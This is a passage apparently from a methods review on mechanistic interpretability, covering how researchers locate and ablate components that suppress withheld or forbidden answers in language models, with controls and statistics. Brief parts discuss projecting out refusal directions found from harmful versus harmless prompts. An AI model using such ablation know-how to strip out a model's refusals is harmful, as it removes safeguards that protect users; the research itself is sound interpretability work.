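The researchers found a second failure by looking up which words the heads' weights lowered most. Describing the model as an assistant "to Trump" stopped it from naming the 45th US president correctly. The California trick also worked on the 13-billion-parameter model, but the researchers found no equivalent for the 70-billion one. These cases show that the heads also respond to words that the prompt has not forbidden. The ablation shows that one head was necessary for the mistake on the "floor" prompt, but that head might not be necessary when the prompt actually forbids "California", because many other components then suppress the word too.

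A component can also do the opposite of what its weights suggest. A neuron's effect on a word depends on both its weights and its activation, and a negative activation reverses the effect. A neuron whose weights appear to lower the logit for "California" may raise it instead. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, Oskin found negative activations in nearly half of the components that supported a prediction. When Oskin amplified components with negative activations but ignored the sign, the logits moved in the direction the weights suggested in only 4% to 11% of cases.

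Ahmad and colleagues tested labels based on weights in four models that judged statements true or false. They chose neurons and other directions whose weights raised or lowered the scores of words for truth or falsity, before measuring their effects. Only one or two per model accounted for a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. Many of the others had no measurable effect or shifted the model toward the opposite verdict.

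### When a banned concept remains readable

Researchers can also look for places where the model still represents a concept it was told not to mention. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) is named after a psychology experiment in which people told not to think of a white bear found it harder to avoid the thought. One prompt asked a model to describe an arctic environment, in versions that told it to include a white bear, told it not to mention one, or left the bear out. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect each of 17 concepts in the activity of Llama-3.1-8B.

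The banned concepts remained easy to detect. With activity averaged over all tokens, the mean probe score in layer 1 was 0.16 when the prompt left the concept out and 0.79 when it banned the concept. Part of this difference arises because the average includes the words of the ban itself. The largest gap at the last token was smaller, from 0.39 to 0.67. Concepts also remained detectable when the prompt described the banned concept instead of naming it, for example as a large white mammal living in the arctic, although a description also conveys the concept. Scores were highest when the prompt asked for the concept, lower when it banned the concept, and lowest when it left the concept out.

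This is good evidence that a ban does not erase the concept from the model's activity, but it does not show what keeps the concept out of the reply. The remaining information might be used by a suppressing component, or it might be left over from reading the instruction and have no effect. There may also have been little to suppress, because the model mentioned the concept in only 10% of replies when the prompt didn't mention it. The Llama-2 study had a stronger starting point, since its model could already give the answer. Ramnauth and Scassellati describe their evidence as correlational and say interventions are needed to establish whether the remaining information affects the reply.

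Attention patterns have the same limitation. Ramnauth and Scassellati found that heads on average attended less to the concept's words when the prompt banned the concept than when it asked for it. One head in layer 14 showed the strongest opposite pattern, which makes it a reasonable candidate for ablation but doesn't show that it suppresses the concept. In Rana's experiment, Qwen attended more to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 90% of failed bans and 93% of successful ones, so this pattern doesn't explain the failures. The first version of Rana's paper did not include this comparison.

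### Testing candidates on new prompts

Every search that keeps the highest-scoring components has a selection bias, because a component can rank highly through its real effect, chance variation in the prompts, or both. Suppose none of Llama-2's 1,057 components had any effect and their measured scores differed only through independent, normally distributed noise. The highest score would be about 3.2 standard errors above zero, and the top 35 would average about 2.2. On new prompts, the same components would average about zero. Real suppressors would still show an effect on new prompts, but it would usually be smaller than the one measured in the search.

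Wang and colleagues don't describe a separate set of test prompts. Chance can't plausibly explain a thousandfold fall in the odds, but it could have affected which components were selected and how few seemed to be enough. On new facts, the same 35 components might not reproduce the full effect.

The problem also arises when the search uses ablation. Dahiya and Blondin looked for suppressing heads in three fully trained Pythia models by replacing each head's output with an average. In each model they chose the head whose replacement most weakened the preference for the correct name over the repeated one. The three chosen heads attended to the second mention of the repeated name with average weights of 0.93, 0.34 and 0.53. Dahiya and Blondin present these figures as a description of the heads, not as confirmation that they chose correctly. To confirm the choice, they would need to ablate the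 same heads on prompts not used in the search.

Using new prompts does not help if the search selects circuits by the wrong measure. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used separate prompts to find circuits, score them and test them. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from four automated search methods, which can find different circuits for the same behaviour. Circuits are usually scored by how closely their output probabilities match the full model's when activity from other prompts replaces the signals outside the circuit. The circuit with the better score matched fewer of the full model's answers on the test prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

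Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the replaced signals, which give the circuit inputs it would not normally receive. Restoring some of the original signals corrected 96 of 100 selected errors. However, their test of which circuit was better also used replaced signals, so it does not show how the circuits behave inside the intact model. A more direct way to test for suppressors is to ablate the candidates in the otherwise intact model and check whether the correct answer becomes more likely.

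Splitting the prompts by referent is not enough if the same answers appear in both sets. A head that makes the answer "California" less likely might pass a test on new Californian landmarks but have little effect on "Florida" or "Texas".

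## Choosing how to remove a component

Once researchers have a list of candidate suppressors, they must decide what to replace each candidate's activity with. Geva and colleagues set blocks of GPT-2 to zero, while Dahiya and Blondin replaced heads in Pythia with their average output on other prompts. The choice matters because each replacement removes a different part of what a component does, and some also add something new.

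### Four replacement values

Let A(x) be a component's normal activity on prompt x, and M(x) the model's normal output. M(x; a) is the output when researchers set the component's activity to a and let the rest of the model run. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare several ways of choosing a, including these four:

| Method | Replacement a | Question the result answers |
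|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What does the model do if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean | Average of A(x′) over a reference set of prompts | What does the model do if the component stops responding to this particular prompt? |
| Resample | A(x′) for one prompt x′ drawn at random from the reference set | What does the model do if the component responds to a different prompt? |
| Optimal | The constant a* that minimises the average of L(M(x; a), M(x)) | How closely can the model match its normal output without information from the component? |

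L measures how far one output is from another. Researchers can find a* by starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent.

None of these values depends on the prompt being tested, so using any of them removes all the information the component carries about that prompt. Li and Janson call this total ablation. Patching from a matched prompt removes only some of that information, because the replacement keeps whatever the two prompts have in common. Researchers can also replace just a fraction of the activity, which lets them vary the strength of the ablation.

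A replacement can change the output in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. In deletion, later parts of the model lose information they would have used. In spoofing, the new value misleads them, either by resembling a different prompt or by creating a combination that never occurred in training. Li and Janson measured the combined effect for the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, on sentences that repeat one of two names. For the median component, optimal ablation changed the output 11% as much as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. All four methods delete the same information, so the excess over optimal ablation must come from spoofing, which therefore accounts for most of the effect of zero ablation on a typical component in this task.

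Optimal ablation uses the constant that best preserves the model's normal output. When the model is withholding an answer, its normal output lacks that answer, so a constant fitted on such prompts would tend to keep the suppression in place. Fitting the constant to make the correct answer likely would create the opposite bias, because the search might find a value that promotes the answer directly. Researchers can avoid both problems by fitting the constant on ordinary prompts and then using it unchanged on prompts about withheld referents.

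### The reference set

Suppose a component contributes −2 to the correct answer's logit on ordinary prompts and −5 on prompts about withheld referents. For simplicity, this example assumes that no other component reacts when researchers replace this one's activity.

| Replacement | Value inserted | Change on ordinary prompts | Change on withheld prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | +2 | +5 |
| Mean of ordinary prompts | −2 | 0 | +3 |
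| Mean of 90% ordinary, 10% withheld | −2.3 | −0.3 | +2.7 |
| Mean of withheld prompts | −5 | −3 | 0 |

The mixed mean is 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3. Every row uses the same component and prompts, but the measured release of the withheld answer ranges from 0 to 5 logits.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting a head's output into two parts:

A(x) = reference mean + deviation on prompt x

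Zero ablation removes both the component's mean output and its deviation from that mean, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. How much mean ablation removes therefore depends on the reference set used to compute the mean. With an ordinary reference set, it removes −3 of the component's −5 output on withheld prompts. With a reference set of withheld prompts, it removes none of the −5, because the mean is then −5 itself.

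In the table, the +5 is the component's total opposition to the answer, including any constant push of the kind Oskin found throughout GPT-2, and the +3 is the extra opposition when the referent is withheld. Showing that the component responds specifically to withheld referents requires the +3, so the natural reference set contains only ordinary prompts. These should have the same format as the test prompts. If the ordinary prompts are plain statements and the test prompts are questions to a chat model, mean ablation will also remove the component's response to the chat format.

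In every row, the change on withheld prompts exceeds the change on ordinary prompts by 3, because a constant replacement shifts both groups equally. A difference in differences measured in logits would therefore be the same for all four methods, but the model's answers would differ. If the correct answer trails a refusal by 4 logits on withheld prompts, the model gives the correct answer under zero ablation but not under mean ablation. In a real model, later components would also react to the replacement, so even the difference in differences could vary between methods.

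Resampling from the mixed set gives the same average changes as substituting its mean, −0.3 and +2.7. But in individual runs on a withheld prompt, the change is +3 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, when the randomly chosen prompt is also withheld and its activation restores the suppression. Researchers therefore need several draws per prompt so that one unlucky draw doesn't determine the result.

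Researchers sometimes choose an ablation method for convenience. *Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation partly because the practical versions of mean ablation barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It treats a large effect only as evidence that the heads are necessary under complete removal. This limit is reasonable because some of the differences between groups could come from the groups' average outputs.

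### Removing one direction or feature

A suppressing signal may occupy a single direction within a much larger vector. Let h be the activity vector and v a vector of length one that points in the chosen direction. The dot product h·v is the amount of h along v, and projection subtracts that amount:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

The resulting h′ has no component along v and is unchanged in every direction perpendicular to v. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) applies this formula to directions found by comparing a model's average activity on prompts it should decline with that on harmless ones. The paper presents the intervention as a test of whether the direction is relevant to refusal and does not claim that refusal works through it.

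Projection is zero ablation for one direction, and zero may again be an unusual value. If h·v lies between 6 and 10 on every ordinary prompt, projection creates a state the model never normally enters. Setting the amount to the ordinary mean m avoids this:

h′ = h + (m − h·v)v

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that projection removes the information a linear readout could extract, but the resulting vector may not be meaningful. One model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense after the procedure, which a researcher counting only refusals might have scored as a success.

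Researchers can also clamp a sparse-autoencoder feature at a chosen strength c. If fᵢ is the feature's strength on the prompt and dᵢ its direction, the new activity is

h′ = h + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

Setting c to zero removes the feature, while setting it to the feature's average strength on the reference set gives mean ablation. This formula keeps the reconstruction error, which is the part of h that the autoencoder misses. Some researchers instead feed the autoencoder's edited reconstruction into the model, which discards the error. They need to compare the result with that of an unedited reconstruction, because losing the error can change the model's answer even if no feature is edited.

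Null results also call for caution because the error may contain part of the suppressing signal, which clamping the feature would not remove. Larger autoencoders reduce the error only up to a point. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* cites a fit in which the error levels off above zero as the number of features grows.

A feature's average strength does not reliably predict what removing it will do, because the feature may be strongest where the output is most sensitive to it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) estimated the size of this effect in four models. Accounting for it reversed the sign of the average-based prediction in 4% to 26% of estimates for zero ablation, depending on the model, and in 13% to 20% for mean ablation.

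An autoencoder can also split one direction across several features. Suppose the activity is 10 units along v, and the autoencoder rebuilds it from two features that point 80 degrees to either side of v, so that their sideways parts cancel. Removing one feature leaves 5 units along v and adds about 28 units of sideways activity. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many autoencoders can reconstruct a single direction perfectly, and that the leftover error from removing one feature can be arbitrarily large. The proof does not show how often training produces such extreme cases.

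Milder overlap does occur in trained autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found features in larger autoencoders that resembled several features in a smaller one. One check is to train a second autoencoder from a different random start, remove the matching feature there, and compare the two effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) applies this check to an image model. If no single feature matches, a weighted sum of several may.

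### Can an ablation work through a dormant pathway?

Sideways activity of this kind could release an answer through a route the intact model never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction. Their simplest case is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output:

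h = (x, 0, x)

output = (0 × h₁) + (2 × h₂) + (1 × h₃) = x

The first unit follows the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Only the third carries the signal. Now take a direction v that points equally along the first two units. Patching along v uses

h′ = h + (p′ − p)v

where p is the amount along v on the current input and p′ the amount on the other input. Patching from input 5 into input 1 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5. The direction seems to carry the input, although it only does so because the patch has woken the dormant unit.

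Ablation by projection has the same problem, since it is the case where p′ is zero. On input 1, projection produces (0.5, −0.5, 1) and an output of 0. A researcher would conclude that the direction was necessary, even though neither of its units contributed to the original output.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small, on sentences that repeat a name. They trained a direction in one MLP block to carry the order of the two names, then measured how far patching it reduced the model's preference for the correct name. The reduction was 46.7%. Patching the whole block, which includes that direction, gave −8%, a slight increase in the preference. When the researchers stripped out the part of the direction that the block's output weights ignore, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream held up much better, with reductions of 140.7% before the same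 step and 127.5% after it. (Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.)

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the stripping test to the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Patching from input 5 into input 1 along that unit gives 5, but after the stripping step it gives 1.8, a fifth of the intended change. A correct direction can therefore fail the test too. Wu and colleagues argue that real representations will usually include some activity that the next weights ignore, and that this is normal.

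They also disputed the evidence from GPT-2, where the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They read this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They objected to the logit measure too, because the preference can roughly halve without changing the answer, as when the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often share a task, so three with an effect of this size could together change the answer. They had also acknowledged that in the small network, rotating the coordinates makes the misleading direction the faithful one.

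The reply shows that the stripping test is not enough to identify a misleading direction. It does much less to explain why patching one direction had a large effect while patching the whole block had almost none. Researchers testing for suppression should therefore ablate the whole component as well as the direction. If ablating the direction releases the answer but ablating the whole component does not, one explanation is a dormant pathway. Another is that the component contains both a suppressing part and a promoting part, so the effects of removing them cancel out.

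Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) extended the concern beyond trained directions in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They compared natural activity with activity after three common interventions: adding the average difference between two groups of prompts, substituting an autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching a trained subspace. All three moved the activity outside its natural distribution. Grant and colleagues consider this harmless for many claims if the change doesn't affect later layers, but a problem if it activates a pathway that is normally inactive.

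Grant and colleagues built a small network to illustrate the second case. Adding the average difference between classes A and B made the network classify both B inputs as A, as intended. But for one of those inputs, the entire score came from a unit that was inactive on every natural input. Keeping the edited activity within mixtures of natural A activity removed the effect. They recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activity and repeating it in other contexts, because an edit can look harmless on one set of prompts and change the behaviour on another. They don't yet have a reliable way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones.

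### When the method changes the result

*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) provides an example of ablation methods disagreeing. He and Wu trained small language models whose modules exchange messages through a shared channel, the workspace. To answer "Where is the football?", a model has to combine one module's record of who holds the football with another module's record of where that person is. In two models, He and Wu added a second route between these modules and zeroed the workspace on half of the training examples.

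| | Correct answers out of 512, intact | Lost under zero ablation | Lost under resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 364 | 22 | 96 |
| Second model | 363 | 6 | 84 |

Zero ablation made the workspace look almost unnecessary because training had prepared the models for an empty workspace, so they could fall back on the second route. He and Wu confirmed that the models did use the workspace by inserting a message from another input. They chose the message so that the receiving module would produce a different answer depending on whether it ignored the message, copied the message's answer or combined the message with its own records. The inserted message changed 76 outputs in the first model and 134 in the second to the answer expected from combining, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same size.

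Resampling has its own bias, because it brings in information from another prompt. He and Wu measured this in four models without the second route. On questions that needed both modules, zero, mean and resample ablation gave similar results, leaving 108 to 140 correct answers out of 512. On questions that one module could answer alone, zero and mean ablation changed the number of correct answers by between −14 and +17, while resampling reduced it by 8 to 76. These questions did not need the workspace, so the message from the other prompt must have disrupted the answers. Some of the 96 and 84 losses in the two-route models may have the same cause.

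The choice of ablation method can greatly change the size of an effect without changing the main conclusion. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the neurons most important for language tasks in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Accuracy on those tasks fell by 19.6 percentage points when the neurons' activations were replaced with those from a prompt with a different answer, and by 6.2 points when they were replaced with a mean. The first replacement pushes the model towards a wrong answer. Under both methods, accuracy on other tasks fell by less than one point, so the neurons still appeared specialised. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested circuits for six tasks, and their conclusions were the same with zero ablation and mean ablation.

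Zero and mean ablation agree more closely in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) measured how closely the accuracy drops from the two methods correlated on grammatical tasks. The correlation was at least 0.988 in most models, including Llama and Mistral, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the models with high correlations, average activations were almost exactly zero, so the two methods inserted nearly the same value. GPT-2's averages were often well away from zero. Agreement between the two methods is therefore weak support for a result when the mean is close to zero, and researchers can check the mean before running either ablation.

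The choice of replacement also affects the search for candidate components. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found that gradient-based methods that identified important components well under patching did much worse under zero ablation. If researchers choose candidates by patching and then test them by zeroing, a failure may be due to the change of method.

### Which methods to run together

For a head or an MLP block, the main test should be mean ablation with a reference set of ordinary prompts, because it isolates the component's extra response to withheld referents. Zero ablation also removes the component's constant contribution. Resampling from the same set, with several draws per prompt, checks that the result does not depend on an average that no real prompt produces. For a direction, researchers can set the activation along it to its mean on ordinary prompts, compare that with setting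 it to zero, and ablate the whole component. For an autoencoder feature, they should keep the error term and repeat the test with a second autoencoder.

If all of these release the correct answer on withheld prompts and leave the control groups largely unchanged, the choice of replacement is unlikely to explain the result. The main disagreements have different explanations:

| Result | Possible explanations | Next step |
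|---|---|---|
| Zero releases the answer, mean does not | The component opposes answers in general, or zero is an abnormal value | Compare the logit changes on ordinary prompts, and check whether zero is within the normal range |
| Mean releases the answer, resampling does not | The average is an unnatural state, or the sampled activity brings in foreign information | Resample from prompts that match more closely |
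| Resampling changes the answer, zero and mean do not | Foreign information disrupts the model, or the model copes well with a missing signal | Insert activity for which each explanation predicts a different answer |
| Removing a direction releases the answer, removing the whole component does not | The edit wakes a dormant pathway, or the component also promotes the answer | Measure how far the edit moves the activity, and ablate the component's other parts |

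When ablation methods give conflicting results, a majority vote would be a poor way to resolve the conflict because two methods may share the same fault. Until a further test distinguishes between the possible explanations, researchers should state what replaced the component's output. For example, they could report that the answer returns when a head's output is set to zero but not when it is set to its average on ordinary prompts.

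## Controls for general damage, specificity and chance

Even when an answer returns under several ablation methods, the cause may be more general damage to the model. Ablation can weaken the model's ability to follow instructions, so that it outputs "California" because it no longer follows bans of any kind. It can also make the model less certain of everything. Suppose a model gives a refusal 95% probability, the correct answer 2% and three wrong answers 1% each. Halving every logit raises the correct answer to 10%, even though nothing was suppressing that answer in particular, and it goes from twice as likely as each wrong answer to about 1.4 times as likely.

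### Matched random components

The simplest control is to remove the same number of randomly chosen components and see how often the answer returns. The random components should also match the candidates in type, because an MLP block usually does more than a single attention head.

Controls should also come from the same layer as the parts being tested. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested how models continue sequences such as the days of the week. Removing five selected heads from the first layer of OLMo 1B reduced its accuracy from 80.5% to zero. But removing five random heads from the same layer reduced accuracy by 57.5 percentage points on average, so most of the loss came from disrupting a layer that processes every input. Researchers can also spread the removed parts across layers, as *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate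 Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) does, so that damage to one critical layer cannot explain the result.

Matching the control to the ablation by size of activity matters most when researchers remove a direction. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, a random direction captures on average 1/4,096 of the squared length, or about 0.02%, so projecting it out changes almost nothing. Removing nearly any meaningful direction will have a larger effect. A fairer control moves the activity by the same distance as the real ablation, along a direction in which the activity normally varies.

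A single random set is not enough. When Xu removed five heads that OLMo used on sentences with a repeated name, accuracy fell by 32 points. The first random set raised accuracy by 5 points, which made the selected heads look uniquely important. Over ten random sets, the average was a loss of 6.6 points, with a standard deviation of 9.3. Researchers can turn such draws into a p-value:

p = (1 + number of random sets with an effect at least as large) ÷ (1 + number of random sets)

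*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that the number of draws limits how small the p-value can be. With 10 draws it cannot fall below 1/11, or about 0.09, while with 20 it can reach 0.048.

The result also depends on where the random components come from. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, compared four published circuits with 100 random circuits each. They tested whether removing the published circuit did more damage than removing a random one in at least 90% of comparisons. All four passed when the random circuits came from outside the published circuit. One of them, a circuit for completing Python documentation, failed when the random circuits could also include parts of the published one.

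Removing a component can outperform a random control even if the component only looks like a suppressor. Xu told Pythia 1B where two people lived and tested whether it could name the city of one of them. Removing five heads raised accuracy from 49% to 86.4%, while removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 7.6 points. But four of the five were attention sinks, heads that mostly attend to the first token regardless of the text. Xu concludes that their general output had been interfering with the task. Some of the gain may also have come from the model naming cities more often. Before the ablation, it already ranked the correct city above the other one on 73.2% of prompts, but it often ranked an unrelated word above both. Up to 24 of the 37 points gained could have come from unrelated words no longer outranking the correct city.

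### Specificity: the study by Li and Subramani

Components whose removal has a larger effect than removing random ones may still be important for almost everything the model does. To test for this, Li and Subramani removed each task's circuit and compared the damage with the damage from removing other tasks' circuits. They used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, sentences with a repeated name, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard parts of a science exam benchmark.

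Li and Subramani found circuits with two methods that estimate the effect of patching every component without running a separate experiment for each. EAP-IG multiplies the change in a component's activity between two matched prompts by a gradient, which measures how sensitive the answer is to that activity. It averages the gradient over five steps between the prompts. RelP replaces the gradient with a signal that passes credit for the output back through the layers. For each of 1,000 examples, they kept the highest-scoring 10% of components. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept in at least half of the examples. They did this once for attention heads and MLP blocks, and again for individual MLP neurons.

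They then set each circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Their measure of necessity allows for the loss of capacity that comes from removing anything:

necessity = (accuracy without a matched random set − accuracy without the circuit) ÷ accuracy of the intact model

The random set comes from outside the circuit and has the same number of components of each type. A necessity of 0.56 means that removing the circuit cost 56% of the model's original accuracy on top of what the random set cost. The second measure compares circuits with each other:

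specificity gap = accuracy lost on a task without its own circuit − average accuracy lost on that task without another task's circuit

| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Median share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |

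Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks beat the random control on average, but removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task only 0.7 or 5.4 points more than removing another task's circuit. The 5.4 figure averages gaps of about 13 points in the two Gemma models and close to zero in the other three. Neuron circuits were much more specific but also inconsistent, because the neurons that mattered for one addition problem mostly didn't matter for the next.

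The size of the circuits explains part of the low specificity. Under EAP-IG, the addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B contained about 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, and removing those would disrupt almost any task. Only about two blocks remained outside the circuit for a random control that needed 24, so the control cannot have been a full match, which makes the circuit's necessity score less reliable. Overlap between circuits cannot be the only other cause, because when Li and Subramani removed only the components that one task's circuit did not share with another's, they usually harmed other tasks at least as much as the intended one. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost an average of 25%.

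The choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits shared 23% of their combined heads and MLP blocks and 16% of their combined neurons. Two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks shared 56% of their heads and MLP blocks.

Consistency across prompts matters because an average circuit can miss what the model uses on a particular prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani removed the 256 autoencoder features that appeared in at least half of the repeated-name examples, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Removing each example's own top features instead cut the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, which means its probability fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples.

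In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found another case where beating random controls did not establish specificity. They extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from Pythia models, using separate sets of rare and common tokens. Every circuit outperformed 100 random circuits of the same size, and circuits from different token-frequency ranges had different connections. But connections found for only one range still gave the other ranges 81% to 97% of the accuracy gain they gave their own. The circuits differed mainly because the search had several equally good options.

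A test of suppression needs the same kind of comparison. To test whether certain heads specifically suppress forbidden words, researchers could also ablate the components that stop a model from repeating a city it has already listed. If both ablations release the forbidden word equally well, the heads are not specific to forbidden words. The necessity formula also needs a small change. The intact model gives almost no correct answers about withheld referents, so dividing by that number would inflate the result. For a forbidden word, researchers can instead divide by the model's accuracy when the prompt does not forbid the word.

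### Abilities that should stay the same

Hardy and Padó looked for features that detect ungrammatical sentences, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical. They ranked features by how much more active they were on the ungrammatical sentences, removed the top ones, and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of randomly chosen features.

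In GPT-2, removing the features selected for subject-verb agreement raised the log-likelihood of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and of grammatical sentences by 0.23, so the features were lowering the likelihood of both. With ungrammatical sentences alone, the features would have looked like a successful detector, because removing random features lowered the log-likelihood of those sentences by 0.02. The result for quantifiers, such as "every" and "some", was more selective, with gains of 0.44 for ungrammatical sentences and 0.13 for grammatical ones. It still failed, because Hardy and Padó allowed a change of no more than 0.05 in grammatical sentences.

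The selectivity test was stricter than it first appears. As calculated, it required the ungrammatical sentence to become more likely than the grammatical one after the ablation, not just to gain more likelihood. This could have ruled out features with a weak but selective effect. A looser test would still not have supported the hypothesis as a whole, because most phenomena also failed the separate test on grammatical sentences.

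Researchers testing suppression should check tasks unrelated to recall, such as arithmetic, and other kinds of instructions, as well as known referents. If the model also stops following a request to answer in one word, the ablation has probably weakened instruction-following in general. They should also check fluency by measuring the probability the model assigns to ordinary text and looking for repetition or nonsense in its replies.

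### Double dissociation

An apparent suppressor can pass all these checks because refusals are easier to disturb than confident answers. If the model scores a refusal only slightly above the correct answer, minor damage may reverse their order but leave a confident answer to another question unchanged. Researchers can test for this with a double dissociation, in which two ablations have opposite patterns of effects. Here, the second ablation removes a component that helps the model recall facts.

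| Component removed | Answers about withheld referents | Answers about known referents |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressor | Return | Stay correct |
| Recall component | Stay absent | Get worse |

In the table, the ablation that did more harm to known answers released fewer withheld ones. If the ablations differed only in how much general damage they did, it should have released more. But after the recall component is removed, withheld answers may stay absent only because the model can no longer recall them. Researchers should therefore check that the model still refuses, or still obeys the ban, as often as it did before the ablation.

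Bayat Makou and colleagues used a double dissociation to check that their methods could detect real specialisation. They trained ten small models on a task where the first token determined whether the model should copy an answer from the prompt or give one it had memorised. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, removing the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but spared memorised answers, and removing the MLP blocks in the same layers had the opposite effect. The methods that had found no specialisation by token frequency found clear differences between the two rules in all six models. This makes the earlier null result more convincing, although a four-layer model with two such different rules is an easy test.

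Similar patterns occur in much larger models. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* tested 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, removing the most important 0.1% of neurons for one task and measuring accuracy on the others. Removing neurons for a language task lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 points on non-language tasks. Removing neurons for a physical-reasoning task lowered accuracy by 16.0 points on other physical-reasoning tasks and by 4.1 points elsewhere. Models without the language neurons made grammatical errors but mostly reasoned correctly, while models without the physical-reasoning neurons reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

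A double dissociation shows that two abilities can fail separately, but it doesn't show how either works. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) makes this limit explicit by treating the effects of an ablation as a stress test of the model, not a description of the removed component's normal function.

### Restoring, weakening and repeating

After an ablation releases an answer, researchers can restore the original activity and see whether the answer disappears again. Restoring everything returns the model to its starting state, so this mainly checks for errors in the code. Restoring one component at a time is more informative. If removing 35 components releases "California", restoring each one alone can show which of them suppress the word without help from the rest.

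Varying the strength of an ablation can show whether the result depends on an extreme intervention. If A(x) is the component's activity and a is the replacement, researchers can use

new activity = (1 − s) × A(x) + s × a

and increase s from 0 to 1. As s increases, a suppressor's removal should raise the correct answer's logit relative to similar answers. General damage also grows with strength, and the random control needs the same series of steps.

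The effect of ablation does not always grow steadily as more is removed. Shi and colleagues removed connections from published circuits in GPT-2 small, starting with the least important. They could remove about half of a circuit for comparing years, and about a fifth of the circuit for repeated names, before the circuit matched the full model less well. As they removed more of the repeated-name circuit, the match rose and fell, which they connect to heads that work against the correct name. An uneven effect can therefore mean that a set of components contains both promoters and suppressors.

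Repeating a test with new wordings and tasks shows whether the effect depends on the original prompts. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search for sets of heads whose removal gives a model the symptoms of a particular language disorder. Sets found with one task rarely had the intended effect on a second task. Two sets can also share heads by accident, and the expected number is

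shared heads expected by chance = (size of set 1 × size of set 2) ÷ total number of heads

In one Pythia-1B comparison, the sets for two disorders shared 3 heads, compared with 2.5 expected by chance.

Repeating a test in another model requires a new search for the relevant components, because the same behaviour may depend on different ones. Xu compared three models of similar size on sentences with a repeated name. Removing the heads that attend to the previous token lowered accuracy by 82 points in Pythia, but raised it by 6 points in OLMo and by 26 in OLMoE, a related model that sends each token through only some of its MLP units. Failing to find the same type of head in a second model is therefore weak evidence against the original result.

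### Sample size, statistical tests and grading

The sample size in these experiments is usually the number of referents. Ten wordings of a question about the same athlete are not ten independent tests, because the model either learned about that athlete or didn't. If about half the withheld answers return, 100 referents give a 95% margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points, and 400 give roughly 5. With Li and Subramani's 200 evaluation examples, the margin on a single accuracy figure can reach 7 points. Their 5.4-point gap is an average over 30 combinations of model and task, but a gap of that size would be hard to interpret for one task in one model.

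Testing the candidate and control ablations on the same referents makes smaller effects detectable. Suppose that out of 100 withheld referents, the model names 40 after the candidate ablation and 30 after a random one. If these were separate groups of referents, the difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.14). If they were the same referents, the model might name 28 after both ablations, 12 only after the candidate ablation and 2 only after the random one. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1.3% of the time if the ablations were equally effective.

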